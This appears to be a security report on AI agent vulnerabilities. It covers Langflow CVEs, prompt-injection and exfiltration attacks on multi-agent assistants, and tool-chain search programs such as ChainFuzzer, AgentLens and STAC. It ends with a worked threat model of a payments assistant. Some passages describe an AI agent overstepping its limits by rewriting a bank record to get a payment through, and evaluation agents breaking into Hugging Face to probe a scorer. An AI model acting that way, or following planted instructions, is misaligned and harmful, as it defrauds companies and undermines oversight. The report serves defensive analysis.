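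Google's ADK included an assistant for developers that could write files. Callahan (2026), in *Check Point Finds 11 Flaws Across Every Major Agent Framework*, reports that anyone who could reach the assistant over the network could use it without logging in, and that one of ADK's deployment commands published it to the cloud along with the application. An attacker could make the assistant write Python code that ran when the application loaded the file, and so obtain the application's keys. Google at first refused to treat this as a bug. It later made changes that Callahan calls a partial fix and paid $3,133.70, but it issued no CVE. morphic could not find a Google advisory that confirms this sequence of events, so this account relies on the researchers and the press.

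Check Point sells protection for agents, but other evidence supports its findings. Microsoft's own advisories describe two serious flaws in Semantic Kernel, another of its frameworks. One let attackers run code through a search filter, and the other let an agent's file-transfer tool write to any path on the machine. *SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026), a survey of attacks on agents, cites a study that found 19 flaws allowing remote code execution across 11 frameworks. The survey argues that security risks also come from how designers combine tools and stages.

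According to Tal, most of the repairs were simple because the developers had left out a check or made a wrong calculation. He expects many agent failures in 2026 and thinks very few will be caused by the model. His research can't establish this, because he and Porat looked for bugs in framework code and did not count other kinds of failures for comparison.

He also says that he and Porat broke the separation between customers' programs on the same machine at Cloudflare, and that Cloudflare rated two of the flaws as critical and paid for them. It then published neither a CVE nor an advisory, citing a project policy. Cloudflare also distributes the affected software for people to run themselves, and anyone still on a version from January has no notice explaining why they should update. The GitHub leak showed that CVE lists omit workflow-level vulnerabilities, but the lists also omit some ordinary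 bugs that vendors agree are critical.

### What attackers have exploited

The best-documented real attacks are on Langflow, an open-source program for building agents and other AI applications with little code. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) keeps a catalogue of vulnerabilities that it has evidence attackers have used. The catalogue includes at least two Langflow flaws from 2026, according to a copy of one entry at Fixed Intel and a report by the security company Field Effect (2026). The security company VulnCheck has evidence that attackers have used another Langflow flaw, CVE-2026-5027, The Hacker News (2026) reported in June.

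| Flaw | What was wrong | Evidence of exploitation |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-33017 | A stranger could build a public workflow without logging in, and Langflow ran code contained in it | In CISA's catalogue, with a deadline of 8 April 2026 for repairs |
| CVE-2026-5027 | Langflow did not check the names of uploaded files, so an attacker could write a file anywhere on the server | VulnCheck's findings |
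| CVE-2026-9198 | An attacker could get past the login and run code on the server | Added to CISA's catalogue on 4 August 2026 |

The Stack (2026) counted CVE-2026-5027 as the third Langflow flaw that attackers had used that year, after CVE-2026-33017 and the older CVE-2025-34291. A week after the first reports, CISA had not yet listed it. The flaw, which scored 8.8, is an ordinary web bug, a failure to check the names of uploaded files, which web developers have long had to do. Tenable, which found the flaw, tried to reach Langflow's maintainers three times in January and February and published its findings in late March.

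CVE-2026-9198 is more serious, with a score of 9.8. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Active exploitation of Critical Vulnerability in IBM Langflow OSS* warns that an attacker without an account could take over a Langflow server in its default configuration. The flaw affects versions 1.0.0 through 1.10.0. Version 1.9.0 fixes only CVE-2026-5027, so a server updated to that version in June and not updated again was still vulnerable to the flaw that CISA listed in August.

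Workflow-level vulnerabilities have fewer confirmed victims than ordinary code defects. Researchers demonstrated the leak through GitHub's server, EchoLeak, and Meged's attacks on three coding agents, but none of these is known to have harmed a customer. The clearest exception is the theft of Cline's publishing token in February 2026. On current evidence, a company that runs Langflow on the open internet should update it before addressing planted instructions.

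The record is weaker evidence of which kind of flaw is more common. CISA lists only flaws that have a CVE number, which the GitHub leak apparently never received. Attacks on a web server leave signs that security companies know how to look for, whereas a leak through an agent can consist entirely of permitted tool calls from an authorized account, so some victims may not know about it. The proven cases of attackers exploiting ordinary bugs all involve one product. The attack on LangGraph, like most of the Black Hat findings, is a researcher's demonstration, and according to morphic, GitHub's advisory on the loader flaw reports no known exploitation.

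### One application in two frameworks

An experiment from May 2025 appears to contradict Check Point's emphasis on frameworks. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, built the same investment assistant in CrewAI and in AutoGen, using the same instructions, models and tools. Each version had three agents: one took the user's requests and passed them on, one gathered financial news, and one managed the user's shares. Unit 42 then ran nine attacks on each version.

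The attacks worked largely the same way on both frameworks. In three of them, a user got the assistant to reveal its agents, their instructions or the details of their tools. In another, the tool for reading news sites fetched pages from the company's internal network, because nobody had limited which addresses it could access. Two attacks stole credentials through the tool that ran Python code, in one case from a folder that the developers had shared with it by mistake. Unit 42 traced the problems mainly to insecure design, wrong settings and unsafe tools, and stressed that neither framework was itself vulnerable.

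The experiment supports the conclusion that changing frameworks does not fix a badly designed application, but it does not show that the frameworks were free of bugs. Unit 42 used the same tools and instructions in both versions, so any weakness in them would appear in both, and none of the nine attacks targeted the framework's own code. Fifteen months later, Check Point's list included CrewAI and AutoGen. The findings are compatible because Unit 42 tested an application built by a developer, while Check Point tested the frameworks themselves.

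Two of the nine attacks in Unit 42's experiment used ordinary defects in a tool, so the experiment does not show that workflows matter more than components. One was an SQL injection in the tool for viewing transactions, which gave the attacker every customer's transaction history. In the other, a user asked for a transaction by its number, and the tool returned it without checking that it belonged to that user. The request looked innocent, so a prompt filter would not catch it. For the second attack, Unit 42 recommends only scanning the tool for vulnerabilities, which is component testing.

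In the clearest workflow-level case among the nine, instructions planted on a news site led the assistant to summarize the user's conversation and then fetch a page from an attacker-controlled site with the summary in the page's address. The page reader worked as designed both times. The attack follows the same pattern as the invoice errand, with a web page as the source and a second page request as the sink.

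### Four recurring failures

NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents* describes what one of its teams found over six months of testing AI agents by attacking them. The agents ranged from coding tools to always-on assistants, and the exploitable ones typically shared four failures, whatever their framework.

The most common defect was missing access control. Several agents each held one employee's credentials but answered anyone on the internal network, so a colleague could use that employee's access just by asking. Agents that ignored people without permission were much harder to attack.

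The agents' tools could often run arbitrary code. Operators tried to contain this with lists of permitted commands or a second model that judged each command, but a coding agent has to run tests and install packages. An attacker who controls what a test or package contains can run anything through those commands. The ability to write files could also be enough if another program later ran the file or read it as settings. OpenAI's pipeline had a version of this problem with AGENTS.md.

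Many agents could also connect to any address on the internet, which let the testers control the agents' machines directly. Where operators had blocked outgoing traffic, the testers had to do everything through conversation with the agent, which was slower and less reliable.

Agents could also read secrets such as access tokens in plain text. Blocking network access did not fully solve this, because the testers could still persuade an agent to reveal its secrets in the chat.

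NVIDIA doesn't say how many agents it tested or how many had each failure, and most were agents that people reached through chat, so the list reflects experienced testers' impressions. It does agree with Unit 42's findings, though, and it complicates the choice between components and workflows. Framework makers can't patch these failures, because the operator decides who may use the agent and what it can reach. But an operator can look for all four by inspecting one agent's settings, without tracing how a stranger's text might travel through it. A company that hasn't checked those settings will gain little from a more elaborate analysis.

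### What each kind of analysis finds

A reviewer reading LangGraph's code would see that it put a label's name into a database query unchecked, and could recognize the mistake without knowing what the agent does. An administrator can find out that a Langflow server needs an update by comparing a list of installed software with a list of CVEs. Workflow analysis is poorly suited to finding these bugs because it describes each step by its purpose, such as "read the document" or "load the saved state", and the bugs are in what the step does beyond that purpose.

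Component testing would have found nothing wrong with GitHub's server or with the page reader in Unit 42's assistant. It is also a poor guide to how dangerous a known bug is in a particular company. The danger of LangGraph's loader flaw depended on who could influence the rows it loaded. In Microsoft's framework, any user whose text ended up in a checkpoint could influence what was loaded. An analyst who has traced where outside text goes can quickly work out who has that influence, and can tell which components' code to read closely.

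The agent's permissions determine how much an attacker gains from either kind of flaw. The Hacker News' *AWS, Google, and Vercel Agent Flaws Let Attackers Trigger Tools* (2026) notes that an attacker exploiting CoreBreak could do only what the agent could already do. An attacker who can run code on the server doesn't have that limit. According to Check Point, an attacker on a LangGraph server would gain the keys for calling the model, every past conversation, customer records from connected systems, and a position inside the company's network. The attacker can use a stored credential for anything it allows, including actions the agent had no tool for.

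The same bug can do more damage in an agent framework than in a program that resizes photographs, where it might expose only a folder of photographs. Companies give agents access to mail, files and customer databases because the agents would be of little use without it, and they often keep the credentials for all of these in one place. Narrower credentials reduce the damage in both kinds of case. A token limited to a single project would have stopped the leak from GitHub's server, and it would also have been much less useful to someone who had broken into the machine where the agent ran.

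## Automated searches for dangerous chains of tools

A person can trace a stranger's text through a small workflow by hand, but this is harder for an agent with fifty tools, because the tools can combine in thousands of ways and the model chooses the combination at run time. Several research groups have therefore written programs that search for dangerous combinations and then run the agent to see whether they work. ChainFuzzer, which Wu and colleagues presented in March 2026, found the most vulnerabilities, the 365 mentioned earlier. Most of them needed several tools. This is good evidence that agents can follow dangerous chains, but weaker evidence that developers need to fix the chains themselves, because many of the 365 end in the same tools and one repair might fix several.

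### How ChainFuzzer works

Fuzzing means running a program on many varied inputs and watching for failures. ChainFuzzer fuzzes an agent and has access to the source code of the agent's tools. Wu's team illustrates ChainFuzzer with the software patch described earlier, which the agent finds on the web, downloads, saves as a file and runs.

ChainFuzzer starts at the end of the chain, with the tool that runs the file. It searches every tool's code for calls to a fixed list of risky functions, such as those that run a system command or query a database. A tool counts as a sink tool only if its input can reach the risky call. A tool that always runs the same command doesn't count, because outsiders can't change what it runs.

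The program then works backwards from the sink to find tools that could feed it. It links two tools directly if one returns something the other accepts, as with the search and the download. It links them by a stored dependency, which runs through a carrier, if one can save material that the other can later read or run.

These rules link far too many tools. A document summarizer and a tool that creates a database index both handle text, but hardly any task would need one and then the other. A language model therefore discards chains that no sensible task would produce. The researchers checked 200 of the remaining chains by hand and found 183 (91.5%) correct at every link.

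To get the agent to follow the chain, ChainFuzzer then writes a request that spells out the steps in order, runs the agent, and compares the trace with the intended chain. The two may differ because, for example, the agent tried to run a file it never saved or passed the text of a script to a tool that expected a file name. A language model identifies the error and rewrites only the relevant part of the request. ChainFuzzer repeats this process until the agent follows the chain five times in a row. On the 200 sampled chains, agents followed the original requests in 27.05% of runs and the repaired ones in 95.45%.

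Finally, ChainFuzzer places a test input where an attacker could place one, either in the user's request or in material that a tool fetches, such as the downloaded patch. If the model refuses or weakens the input, ChainFuzzer tries variations of it. For system commands, it records a vulnerability once the input reaches the risky function, but for other sinks it also requires evidence such as a web request aimed at an internal address.

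| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Agents tested, all running on GPT-5.1 | 20 |
| Tools in those agents | 998 |
| Sink tools | 199 |
| Candidate chains | 2,388 |
| Chains with a request that worked five times in a row | 2,213 |
| Confirmed vulnerabilities, in 19 of the agents | 365 |
| Vulnerabilities that needed several tools | 302 (82.74%) |

### What the 365 findings count

Wu and colleagues call the 365 vulnerabilities "unique" but never define the word. There are only 199 sink tools, so at least 166 of the vulnerabilities must be additional ones for a tool already counted. Some tools may contain more than one risky call. But ChainFuzzer had about twelve candidate chains for each sink tool, so it probably counted several routes into the same call as separate vulnerabilities.

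If so, a single fix at the sink could close all of those routes. The researchers first suggest that developers make such fixes, by replacing a tool that accepts any command with one that accepts a fixed command and checks its arguments, and by letting a tool that fetches web pages contact only approved hosts. By the three questions used earlier, a flaw is a component defect if such a fix would close it without stopping the agent's work, however many tools lead to it. The software patch example differs because its last tool exists to run files, and no restriction on that tool alone would block a malicious patch and still allow a good one. The 302 multi-tool findings must include both kinds, but Wu's team does not separate them.

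The researchers conclude that testing tools one at a time would miss most of these vulnerabilities. Yet ChainFuzzer's first stage finds each sink by reading the code of a single tool. Single-tool testing would miss the route a stranger's text takes to the sink. Knowing that route helps a developer judge how urgent the flaw is and whether to stop the text earlier. When the researchers removed the stage that builds chains, the total fell from 365 to 63. This is weaker support for their conclusion than it looks, because exactly 63 of the vulnerabilities needed only one tool, so the result follows almost automatically from the design.

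In 225 of the 365 cases (61.64%), the attacker is the user. That is a reasonable assumption for a hosted agent that strangers can use, but on a private laptop the user would be attacking their own machine. The assumption also makes it harder to tell a vulnerability from a feature, because some agents are meant to run code. TaskWeaver, one of the 20, carries out requests by writing and running programs. To count a finding that involves system commands, ChainFuzzer requires only that the user's input reach a risky function, which also happens when such an agent runs what its user asked for. In 135 of the 365 findings, user input led to system commands or program code. Wu and colleagues do not report how many of the tools involved were built to run commands or code, or whether a sandbox contained the result.

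The other 140 cases start with outside material, as the invoice errand does, but their requests may be unrealistic. ChainFuzzer tuned each request until the agent reliably followed the chain, and a real victim would have no reason to word a request that way. Without tuning, agents followed the chain only about a quarter of the time, even though the untuned requests also listed the steps in order. The tests show that an agent can be led through the chain, but they do not measure how often an ordinary request would lead it there.

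ChainFuzzer's total may count one faulty tool several times, and it also omits the harms most specific to agents. All five kinds of sink in its catalogue are classic targets of attacks on code: functions that run system commands, run program code, send web requests, fill in page templates or query databases. The catalogue has no category for emailing a file to the wrong person, paying money or publishing private data, so ChainFuzzer would miss both the invoice errand and the leak through GitHub's server.

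### AgentLens

Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTLENS*, start from a map of the whole agent. Their program reads the agent's code and settings and builds a graph, which the paper defines as:

Gₚ = (Nₚ, Eₚ)

Nₚ is the set of components, such as the interface to the model, the tools and the memory. Each component's entry records its name, type, and details such as its place in the code. Eₚ is the set of dependencies between components. One component may call another, pass data to it, or control whether it runs.

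The program then adds what could go wrong and what should prevent it:

Gₐ = (Nₚ, Eₚ) ∪ (𝒲, 𝒢)

𝒲 is the set of weaknesses, each with a component, a category and a description. 𝒢 is the set of guardrails, each with the component it protects, the kind of check and the exact rule. The union sign is loose notation, because 𝒲 and 𝒢 label existing components rather than adding new ones. The weaknesses come from public vulnerability reports about similar components and from Claude Code, which reviews the agent's source code using ten checklists based on a published list of risks for agents.

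The coding agent Aider has a mode in which one model plans a change and passes the plan to a second model, which edits the files. AgentLens represents the two functions involved as connected components. It also labels the function that passes on the plan as having a weakness, because a setting there switches off a check before the second model receives the plan. The second model therefore relies on a check that never ran.

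Once the map is complete, AgentLens traces paths from every point where an attacker could supply text to every operation with serious effects. It drops paths contained within longer ones. When several paths share the same start, end and weaknesses, it keeps only one, a step that Wu's team does not describe for ChainFuzzer. For each remaining path, a language model then writes a test input that takes the guardrails into account and a conversation of up to five turns that gives the agent a plausible reason to follow the path. Lv's team defined what would count as a security violation before the tests, and security experts reviewed the findings.

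The researchers tested AgentLens on five coding agents: Aider, MetaGPT, Goose, Cline and Roo-Code. It marked 535 components as weak, derived 70 paths from them and confirmed 44 vulnerabilities, taking about forty minutes per agent. Twelve of the 44 have CVE numbers. The totals vary slightly between runs. When the researchers repeated the last stages five times on Aider, they confirmed seven or eight vulnerabilities each time, averaging 7.2. Their reported total of eight is at the top of that range.

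The 12 published cases vary. In one, Roo-Code sent a login code over an unencrypted connection, with no planted text involved. In two others, an agent could read or change files outside its project folder. Three more Roo-Code cases are much closer to the invoice errand, because the agent followed instructions it found in code comments, a project's README file (its introductory document), or a reply from an MCP server. The official entries classify all three as code injection.

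These three entries show that a vulnerability to planted instructions can get a CVE number, at least when a single product both reads the text and acts on it. That was not the case in the leak through GitHub's server.

Lv and colleagues stress that AgentLens joins separate weaknesses into one path, but the average path contained about two weaknesses across all five agents, and only about one in MetaGPT and Cline. Their main example has two weaknesses. A README file presented an internal address of a cloud service as a documentation page, and the user asked Aider to fetch it. Neither the function that picked out the address nor the one that fetched the page checked where the address led. Aider asked the user to confirm, but nothing warned the user that the address was internal.

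A check in the fetching function alone would close this path, so the defect is in one component, even though it takes several steps to reach. The test also needed a cooperative user, who named the internal address in the request and approved the fetch, so the README did not cause the fetch by itself.

### Why a flaw in the code may be out of reach

Lv's team compared AgentLens with two other programs, AgentFuzz and Agent Audit. In *Make Agent Defeat Agent*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used AgentFuzz to find flaws that have since received 23 CVE numbers. AgentFuzz locates risky functions in an agent's code, writes a request likely to lead to them, and adjusts the request according to how close the agent gets. It looks only for flaws that a single request can trigger. Agent Audit, from Zhang, Nian and Zhao's *AGENT AUDIT* (2026), reads an agent's code and settings without running anything.

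| Agent tested | AgentLens | AgentFuzz | Agent Audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Langflow | 11 | 3 | 0 |
| Aider | 8 | 0 | 3 |

The zero for Agent Audit on Langflow means that none of its reports held up when Lv and colleagues checked them. For example, it flagged dummy keys in test files as exposed passwords, although Zhang and colleagues had designed it to give less weight to findings in such files.

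Static analysis can establish that a dangerous function exists and that a tool's input may reach it, but an attacker may still be unable to exploit it. The attacker's text may never reach that tool. The model may never call the tool, or may fill in its arguments from another source. A permission check, a confirmation step or strict input validation may block the call. The code may also belong to a maintenance script that the agent never runs.

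Liu and colleagues measured how often this happens. They searched 20 agents, 13 of which are also in ChainFuzzer's set, and found 828 places where the code calls a risky function. AgentFuzz confirmed 34 vulnerabilities. The researchers then reviewed a random sample of 83 calls it had not flagged. Users had no control over what reached 78 of them, and strict input checks protected another four. An earlier program that relied on reading code reported 10 real flaws and 332 false alarms on the same agents.

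The last call in the sample was a real vulnerability that AgentFuzz had missed, in the agent Devika. Devika stored the attacker's input after one message, and the input reached the risky function only after a second message in the same chat. This is a stored dependency, which a search limited to single requests cannot find. One case in 83 is too few to estimate a rate, and Liu's team considered only attacks by users, not planted documents. But the sample gives a very different impression from ChainFuzzer's 302 multi-tool findings, at least partly because the 83 are risky calls and the 302 seem to be routes.

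Running the agent has the opposite weakness, since a failed test does not prove that a function is unreachable. In Aider, AgentFuzz found 44 risky functions and wrote 30 starting requests, none of which reached its target. AgentLens confirmed eight vulnerabilities in the same program. AgentFuzz was also at a disadvantage because it was designed for and tested on agents that run as web services, while Aider runs in a terminal.

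A test with known answers is more informative than the comparison, because Lv's team ran the comparison itself. The researchers collected 20 published vulnerabilities in OpenClaw, another open-source agent, and AgentLens found 15 of them with no false alarms. Claude Opus 4.6, the language model AgentLens uses, found either none or two without the map. The model may have seen some of the published reports in training, but that would have helped it with or without the map, so the map and the guided tests probably account for most of the difference.

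Agent Audit is still useful as a first check. It scanned 22,009 lines of code in less than a second, fast enough to run after every change. On a benchmark built by its authors, it found 40 of 42 known flaws, with six false alarms, while two general-purpose scanners found 10 and 11. Much of its advantage came from detecting exposed credentials and problems in MCP settings that general scanners don't interpret, such as a server with access to far more folders than it needs. But it follows data only within a single function, so it generally can't detect dangerous chains of tools.

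### Harmless calls in a harmful order

ChainFuzzer's chains end in a function that any security reviewer would recognize as risky. *STAC* (Li, He and colleagues, 2025) instead studies chains of ordinary actions that are harmful only because of their order. In one example, a user asks an agent to compress an important document to save space, then to delete the original as a duplicate, and then to clear out all compressed files, which destroys the only remaining copy.

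Li's team automated the design of such attacks. One model plans a chain of two to six tool calls, in which every call but the last must be harmless by itself. Another carries out the calls in a simulated environment and repairs any that fail. A third writes innocent-sounding requests that would prompt every call before the last. The agent under test then receives these requests and the results of the calls as if the conversation had already taken place. A fourth model has up to three messages to get the agent to make the final call.

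The researchers built 483 cases, many of them set in banking, travel or office work, and ran them on agents using eight language models. The attacks succeeded in 91.2% of cases on average, and the agents openly refused in only about 1%. The success rate was above 90% for seven of the eight models. Attacks on the eighth, a small model called Magistral, seemed to fail more often because it could not complete the tasks.

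Most of the agents' compliance did not depend on splitting the request into harmless parts. On 390 of the cases, the full attack succeeded 95.1% of the time. When the attacker skipped the false conversation history and requested the end result in a single message, the attack still succeeded 72.8% of the time. The false history and the extra attempts together added about 22 percentage points.

In the main tests, the attacker also had the considerable advantage of knowing every tool and all the data in the environment. When Li's team switched to live MCP tools for files and web browsing and showed the attacker only the tools' descriptions, the success rate fell to 35.5%, compared with 12.5% for attacks improvised without a prepared chain. This comparison covers only 32 tasks and one model, GPT-4.1, but it is closer to what an outsider would face. It is also better evidence for the value of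 a chain than the main result, because preparing one nearly tripled the attacker's success rate.

The invented history is realistic where software accepts old messages from outside, as Strands does unless developers protect it. It is less clear why the attacker would need a chain, since someone allowed to delete a file through the agent can just ask it to. The attack makes most sense with a stolen account or a shared agent, where the operator relies on the model to refuse harmful requests from people who have access. An honest employee could also make the three requests about the document by mistake, and the model would have the same reason to detect the problem.

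GPT-4.1 both planned the attacks and judged whether they had worked, although each success involved a real change in the simulated environment. Li and colleagues ran each test once and have not yet had people check a sample of the judgements. The eight models date from 2024 and 2025, so the percentages may not hold for models companies use in late 2026.

Li and colleagues told GPT-4.1 to weigh the harms and benefits of each action in light of the whole conversation, but this helped only briefly. The attacker's success rate on the first message fell from 87.4% to 58.6%, but after three messages it was back at 86.7%. A list of lessons from earlier attacks worked better over three messages, limiting the success rate to 78.1%. The researchers suggest that future systems should ask the user to confirm destructive actions. In their tests, however, the user is the attacker and would agree, so the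 confirmation would have to come from someone else.

### Test results and real attacks

Another search program, AgentDoS, looks for requests that make an agent use up its computing resources. *Autonomy Comes with Costs* reports that AgentDoS found 36 previously unknown vulnerabilities in 20 popular agents. None of the other programs described here searches specifically for this kind of harm.

| Program | Agents tested | Agents with a confirmed flaw | Confirmed flaws | CVE numbers reported |
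|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentFuzz | 20 | 14 | 34 | 23 |
| AgentDoS | 20 | 16 | 36 | 15 |
| ChainFuzzer | 20 | 19 | 365 | None |
| AgentLens | 5 | 5 | 44 | 12 |

The share of agents affected is easier to compare across studies than the number of flaws, because it does not depend on whether a study counts chains, tools or calls. That share ranges from 14 of 20 agents in one study to all five in another. A tester with the source code, a language model and a few hours can apparently find a flaw in most popular open-source agents. A CVE number is a modest outside check on such findings, since it puts a specific claim about a specific product on the public record. Wu and colleagues, who report the largest total, give neither CVE numbers nor replies from developers, so their findings have the least outside confirmation.

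These figures come from well-known open-source projects that the researchers chose and ran on their own machines, so they don't measure how often agents in use are attacked. Wu's team acknowledges that a company's network rules, sandbox or missing credentials could stop a chain that worked in the laboratory. Some of the 20 agents ChainFuzzer tested, such as LangChain and LlamaIndex, are toolkits, and developers pick only the tools they need. A chain through four of those tools endangers only a company that has installed all four in one agent.

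*Security Debt in LLM Agent Applications* is closer to practice because it studies 221 real-world vulnerabilities, which it sorts into 14 types and traces to 15 root causes in seven components. But it doesn't record attacks either, and sorting the vulnerabilities by component has the same drawback as in the survey by Hossain and colleagues.

Li's team cites one real precedent for dividing an attack into innocent-looking parts. Anthropic reported in 2025 that spies had split up an operation this way and had Anthropic's AI carry out the parts. This is good evidence that attackers use the technique to get past a model's refusals. But the spies used the agent as their own tool against other organizations, so we can learn little from the case about how often strangers turn a company's agent against that company. The confirmed break-ins at Langflow, by contrast, exploited ordinary code defects.

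Traces of everyday use would give a better estimate than any of these tests. An operator could count how often ordinary requests lead the agent through the chains that ChainFuzzer or AgentLens flags, and how often outside text is present when this happens. None of the four search programs was tested on such traces.

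## Building a threat model of a workflow: a worked example

ChainFuzzer and AgentLens both need an agent's source code and a working copy of the agent. A company can start earlier by writing a threat model, which describes who might attack a system, what they could reach and which checks might stop them. The example here is an invented payments assistant that is small enough to trace by hand and has weaknesses similar to those in several of the real cases.

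### The assistant and its tools

The assistant works for the accounts department of a manufacturer and has five tools: read email, read a supplier's record, update a supplier's record, send email and schedule a payment. Every morning it goes through the department's mailbox, answers suppliers' questions and updates their records. On Fridays it starts a new session with an empty prompt and schedules payments for the invoices that staff have approved.

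The assistant's designers built in two checks. The payment tool refuses a payment unless the amount matches an approved invoice and the account number matches the supplier's record. The mail tool sends only to addresses that have already written to the department, so nobody can use the assistant to spam strangers. Both checks are hard-coded, and neither has a bug.

### Choosing the adversary

The analyst first decides whose actions to consider, because this determines which inputs count as sources. An outsider can only email the assistant. A malicious user, such as a dishonest employee in the accounts department, can also give it instructions directly. A tool provider, such as the maker of the supplier database, controls the tool's description and results, which both enter the prompt. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*, a brief from an industry body of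 AI developers, points out that a compromised tool can run malicious code and plant instructions at the same time.

An agent can also exceed its scope with no attacker involved. Suppose a manager tells the assistant to get every overdue invoice paid. One payment fails because the account number on the invoice doesn't match the one on record, so the assistant copies the invoice's number into the record and tries again. The payment goes through, although nobody has confirmed that the account is the supplier's.

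In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face. METR, an organization that tests AI systems, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) that about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack, which seemed mainly intended to find out how the evaluation's scorer worked.

The same five tools need a different threat model for each adversary. Harm from an outsider has to start with an email, but harm from a dishonest employee, or from an assistant that oversteps on its own, can start at any tool call. The analysis below assumes an outsider, but a company that lets an assistant pay its invoices should repeat it for the other two adversaries.

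### Stages, carriers and authority

The next step is to record, for each tool, who can influence the data it handles, who may read the result, and what authority it uses.

| Tool | Who can influence what it handles | Who may read the result | Authority it uses | Serious effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read email | Anyone who knows the address | Accounts staff | Reading the whole mailbox | None by itself |
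| Read supplier record | Staff, and anyone whose email leads to an update | Staff and the supplier concerned | Reading every record | None by itself |
| Update supplier record | Anyone whose email the assistant acts on | Staff and the supplier concerned | Changing any field in any record | None until something relies on the record |
| Send email | Anyone whose text is in the prompt | The recipient | Writing in the department's name | Data leaves the company |
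| Schedule payment | Staff, and anyone who can get the record changed | Staff and the bank | Paying from the company's account | Money leaves the company |

A supplier's record may contain an outsider's text, because the assistant can write to it after reading an email. An analyst filling in the entry for reading these records could easily miss this and label them as trusted because they sit in an internal database. The label on a carrier has to reflect everyone who can write to it, including those who can only do so through the agent.

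Three carriers outlast a session: the mailbox, the supplier records and the queue of scheduled payments. The most important fields in the supplier records are the bank account number, which the payment check uses, and a free-text notes field, which could hold instructions.

The security company Snyk recommends mapping much the same things: the data, the authority, and the point at which text that was only context becomes a command (Snyk Labs, *Why Threat Modeling is the Best Defense for AI Agents*, 2026). The table covers the first two. It has no row for the third because, as in strict taint tracking, every call the assistant makes after reading an email must be treated as possibly chosen by an outsider.

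Analysts usually assign such labels by hand. IBM Research describes work on inferring them automatically from an agent's source code, configuration and runtime behaviour. This would save effort when an agent has fifty tools, but it would be hard to infer from the assistant's code that a supplier's prices are confidential.

### From 780 sequences to four open paths

The assistant can call the same tool more than once, so each call has five possibilities. The number of sequences with one to four calls is:

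5 + 5² + 5³ + 5⁴ = 5 + 25 + 125 + 625 = 780

For an agent with fifty tools the total is 6,377,550, and a program such as AgentLens works from a graph of components instead of a list. Invariant Labs (2025) recommends considering every possible combination of tools, which for five tools gives only 32 sets, including the empty set. But a set does not record order, and changing a supplier's account can redirect a payment only if the change happens before the bank has paid. Invariant Labs' own method therefore examines sequences.

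The labels in the table rule out most of the 780.

| Rule | Sequences left |
|---|---|
| All sequences of one to four calls | 780 |
| The last call sends email or schedules a payment, and the assistant reads email before it | 142 |
| No tool appears twice | 50 |
| No other sink comes before the last call | 22 |
| Sequences that move data in the same way count as one | 5 |

The last rule merges sequences whose differences have no effect on the outcome. For a leak, it makes no difference whether the assistant reads a supplier's record before or after the malicious email, since both are in the prompt when it writes its reply. Five paths remain:

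- An email changes a supplier's bank details, and a later payment goes to the new account.
- An email leads the assistant to send out data from supplier records.
- An email leads it to send out other people's messages from the mailbox.
- An email gets an instruction stored in a record's notes, and a later session reads the instruction and sends data out.
- An email asks for payment to a new account without changing the record.

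The payment tool should refuse the request in the last of these, which leaves four open paths.

The count includes Monday's mail session and Friday's payment session as one sequence. In the Friday session, the agent reads a record and schedules a payment, with no email involved. An analyst who modelled each session separately would dismiss the Friday session as harmless and miss the path that can cost the company the most money.

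The rules can also discard a real attack path. They remove the sequence "read email, send email, schedule payment" because it passes through a sink before the last call. But the assistant might write to the employee who approves invoices, and an outsider's text could shape that message and so the approval. The rules miss this path because it includes a person and the labels describe only tools. The number of sequences the first rule removes also depends on the outsider model. If harm can start at any call, the rule leaves 312 sequences that end in a sink instead of 142.

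### Two paths in detail

The table follows the altered bank details and the leak of supplier data from source to sink.

| | Altered bank details | Supplier data sent out |
|---|---|---|
| What the outsider writes | A message in a supplier's name that gives a new account number | A question with planted instructions for an AI assistant |
| Tool calls | Monday: read email, update supplier record. Friday: read supplier record, schedule payment | Read email, read supplier record, send email, all in one session |
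| Carrier between sessions | The supplier's record | None needed |
| Authority used | Changing records and paying from the company's account | Reading every record and writing in the department's name |
| Check on the path | The account number must match the record | The recipient must have written to the department before |
| What the check establishes | The payment and the record agree | The recipient has been in contact |
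| What the workflow takes it to mean | The account belongs to the supplier | The recipient may have the data |
| Harm | The supplier's money goes to the outsider | Other suppliers' prices and bank details leak |

The email about bank details needs no planted instruction, because suppliers do change banks and keeping their records current is the assistant's job. A filter that looks for prompt injection would find nothing in the message, and a model that never obeyed planted instructions would still make the update. Fraudsters have long used this trick on human clerks. A wary clerk can phone the supplier to check, but the assistant has no tool for making calls.

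The payment check passes because both numbers it compares now come from the same email. When only staff could edit the records, a match was good evidence that the account was right. That changed when the designers gave the assistant the update tool, even though nobody changed the payment tool's code. A review of either tool alone would miss this. The path is a workflow-level vulnerability by the three questions used earlier, and a clearer one than most of the real cases.

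The mail tool's rule prevents spam, as intended, but it doesn't stop the leak, because the outsider satisfies it by sending the malicious email. Claude Code's approval of Hugging Face had a similar weakness, because a stranger could use an approved site to receive data.

The slowest and most useful part of the exercise is writing down where each check takes place and who relies on it, as the table does. Snyk Labs gives another example, in which one agent routes work to others. When a request for a customer report contains the word "Slack", the routing agent chooses the route that ends in a public channel before any agent has looked up the customers. No later step checks whether the data is fit to publish. Snyk Labs correctly says that no single agent contains the vulnerability, but in its sample code the function that connects the agents names the public channel, so a programmer reading that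 function could also have caught the mistake.

### Where to cut

A cut is a restriction that blocks a path but still lets the assistant do its work. The analyst can choose where to make the cut, and its location affects what else it protects.

To protect the bank details, the company could let the assistant propose a new account number in the update tool but require an employee to confirm it by calling a phone number already on file. This would be better than holding payments to recently changed accounts, which would give staff time to notice a false number but leave it in the record, where an employee or another program might use it. Confirming the change protects everything that relies on the record. It also stops the assistant from overriding its own payment check when a manager asks it to clear overdue invoices. An employee would have to make a phone call whenever a supplier changes banks.

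The leak is harder to prevent. Frontier Model Forum discusses an email agent with the same problem and suggests processing only emails from trusted senders, limiting which parts of the inbox the agent can read, or sending only to approved recipients. An accounts department has to read mail from new suppliers, so restricting senders would block mail it needs. Restricting recipients looks better, since the mail tool could send only to the address in the supplier's record.

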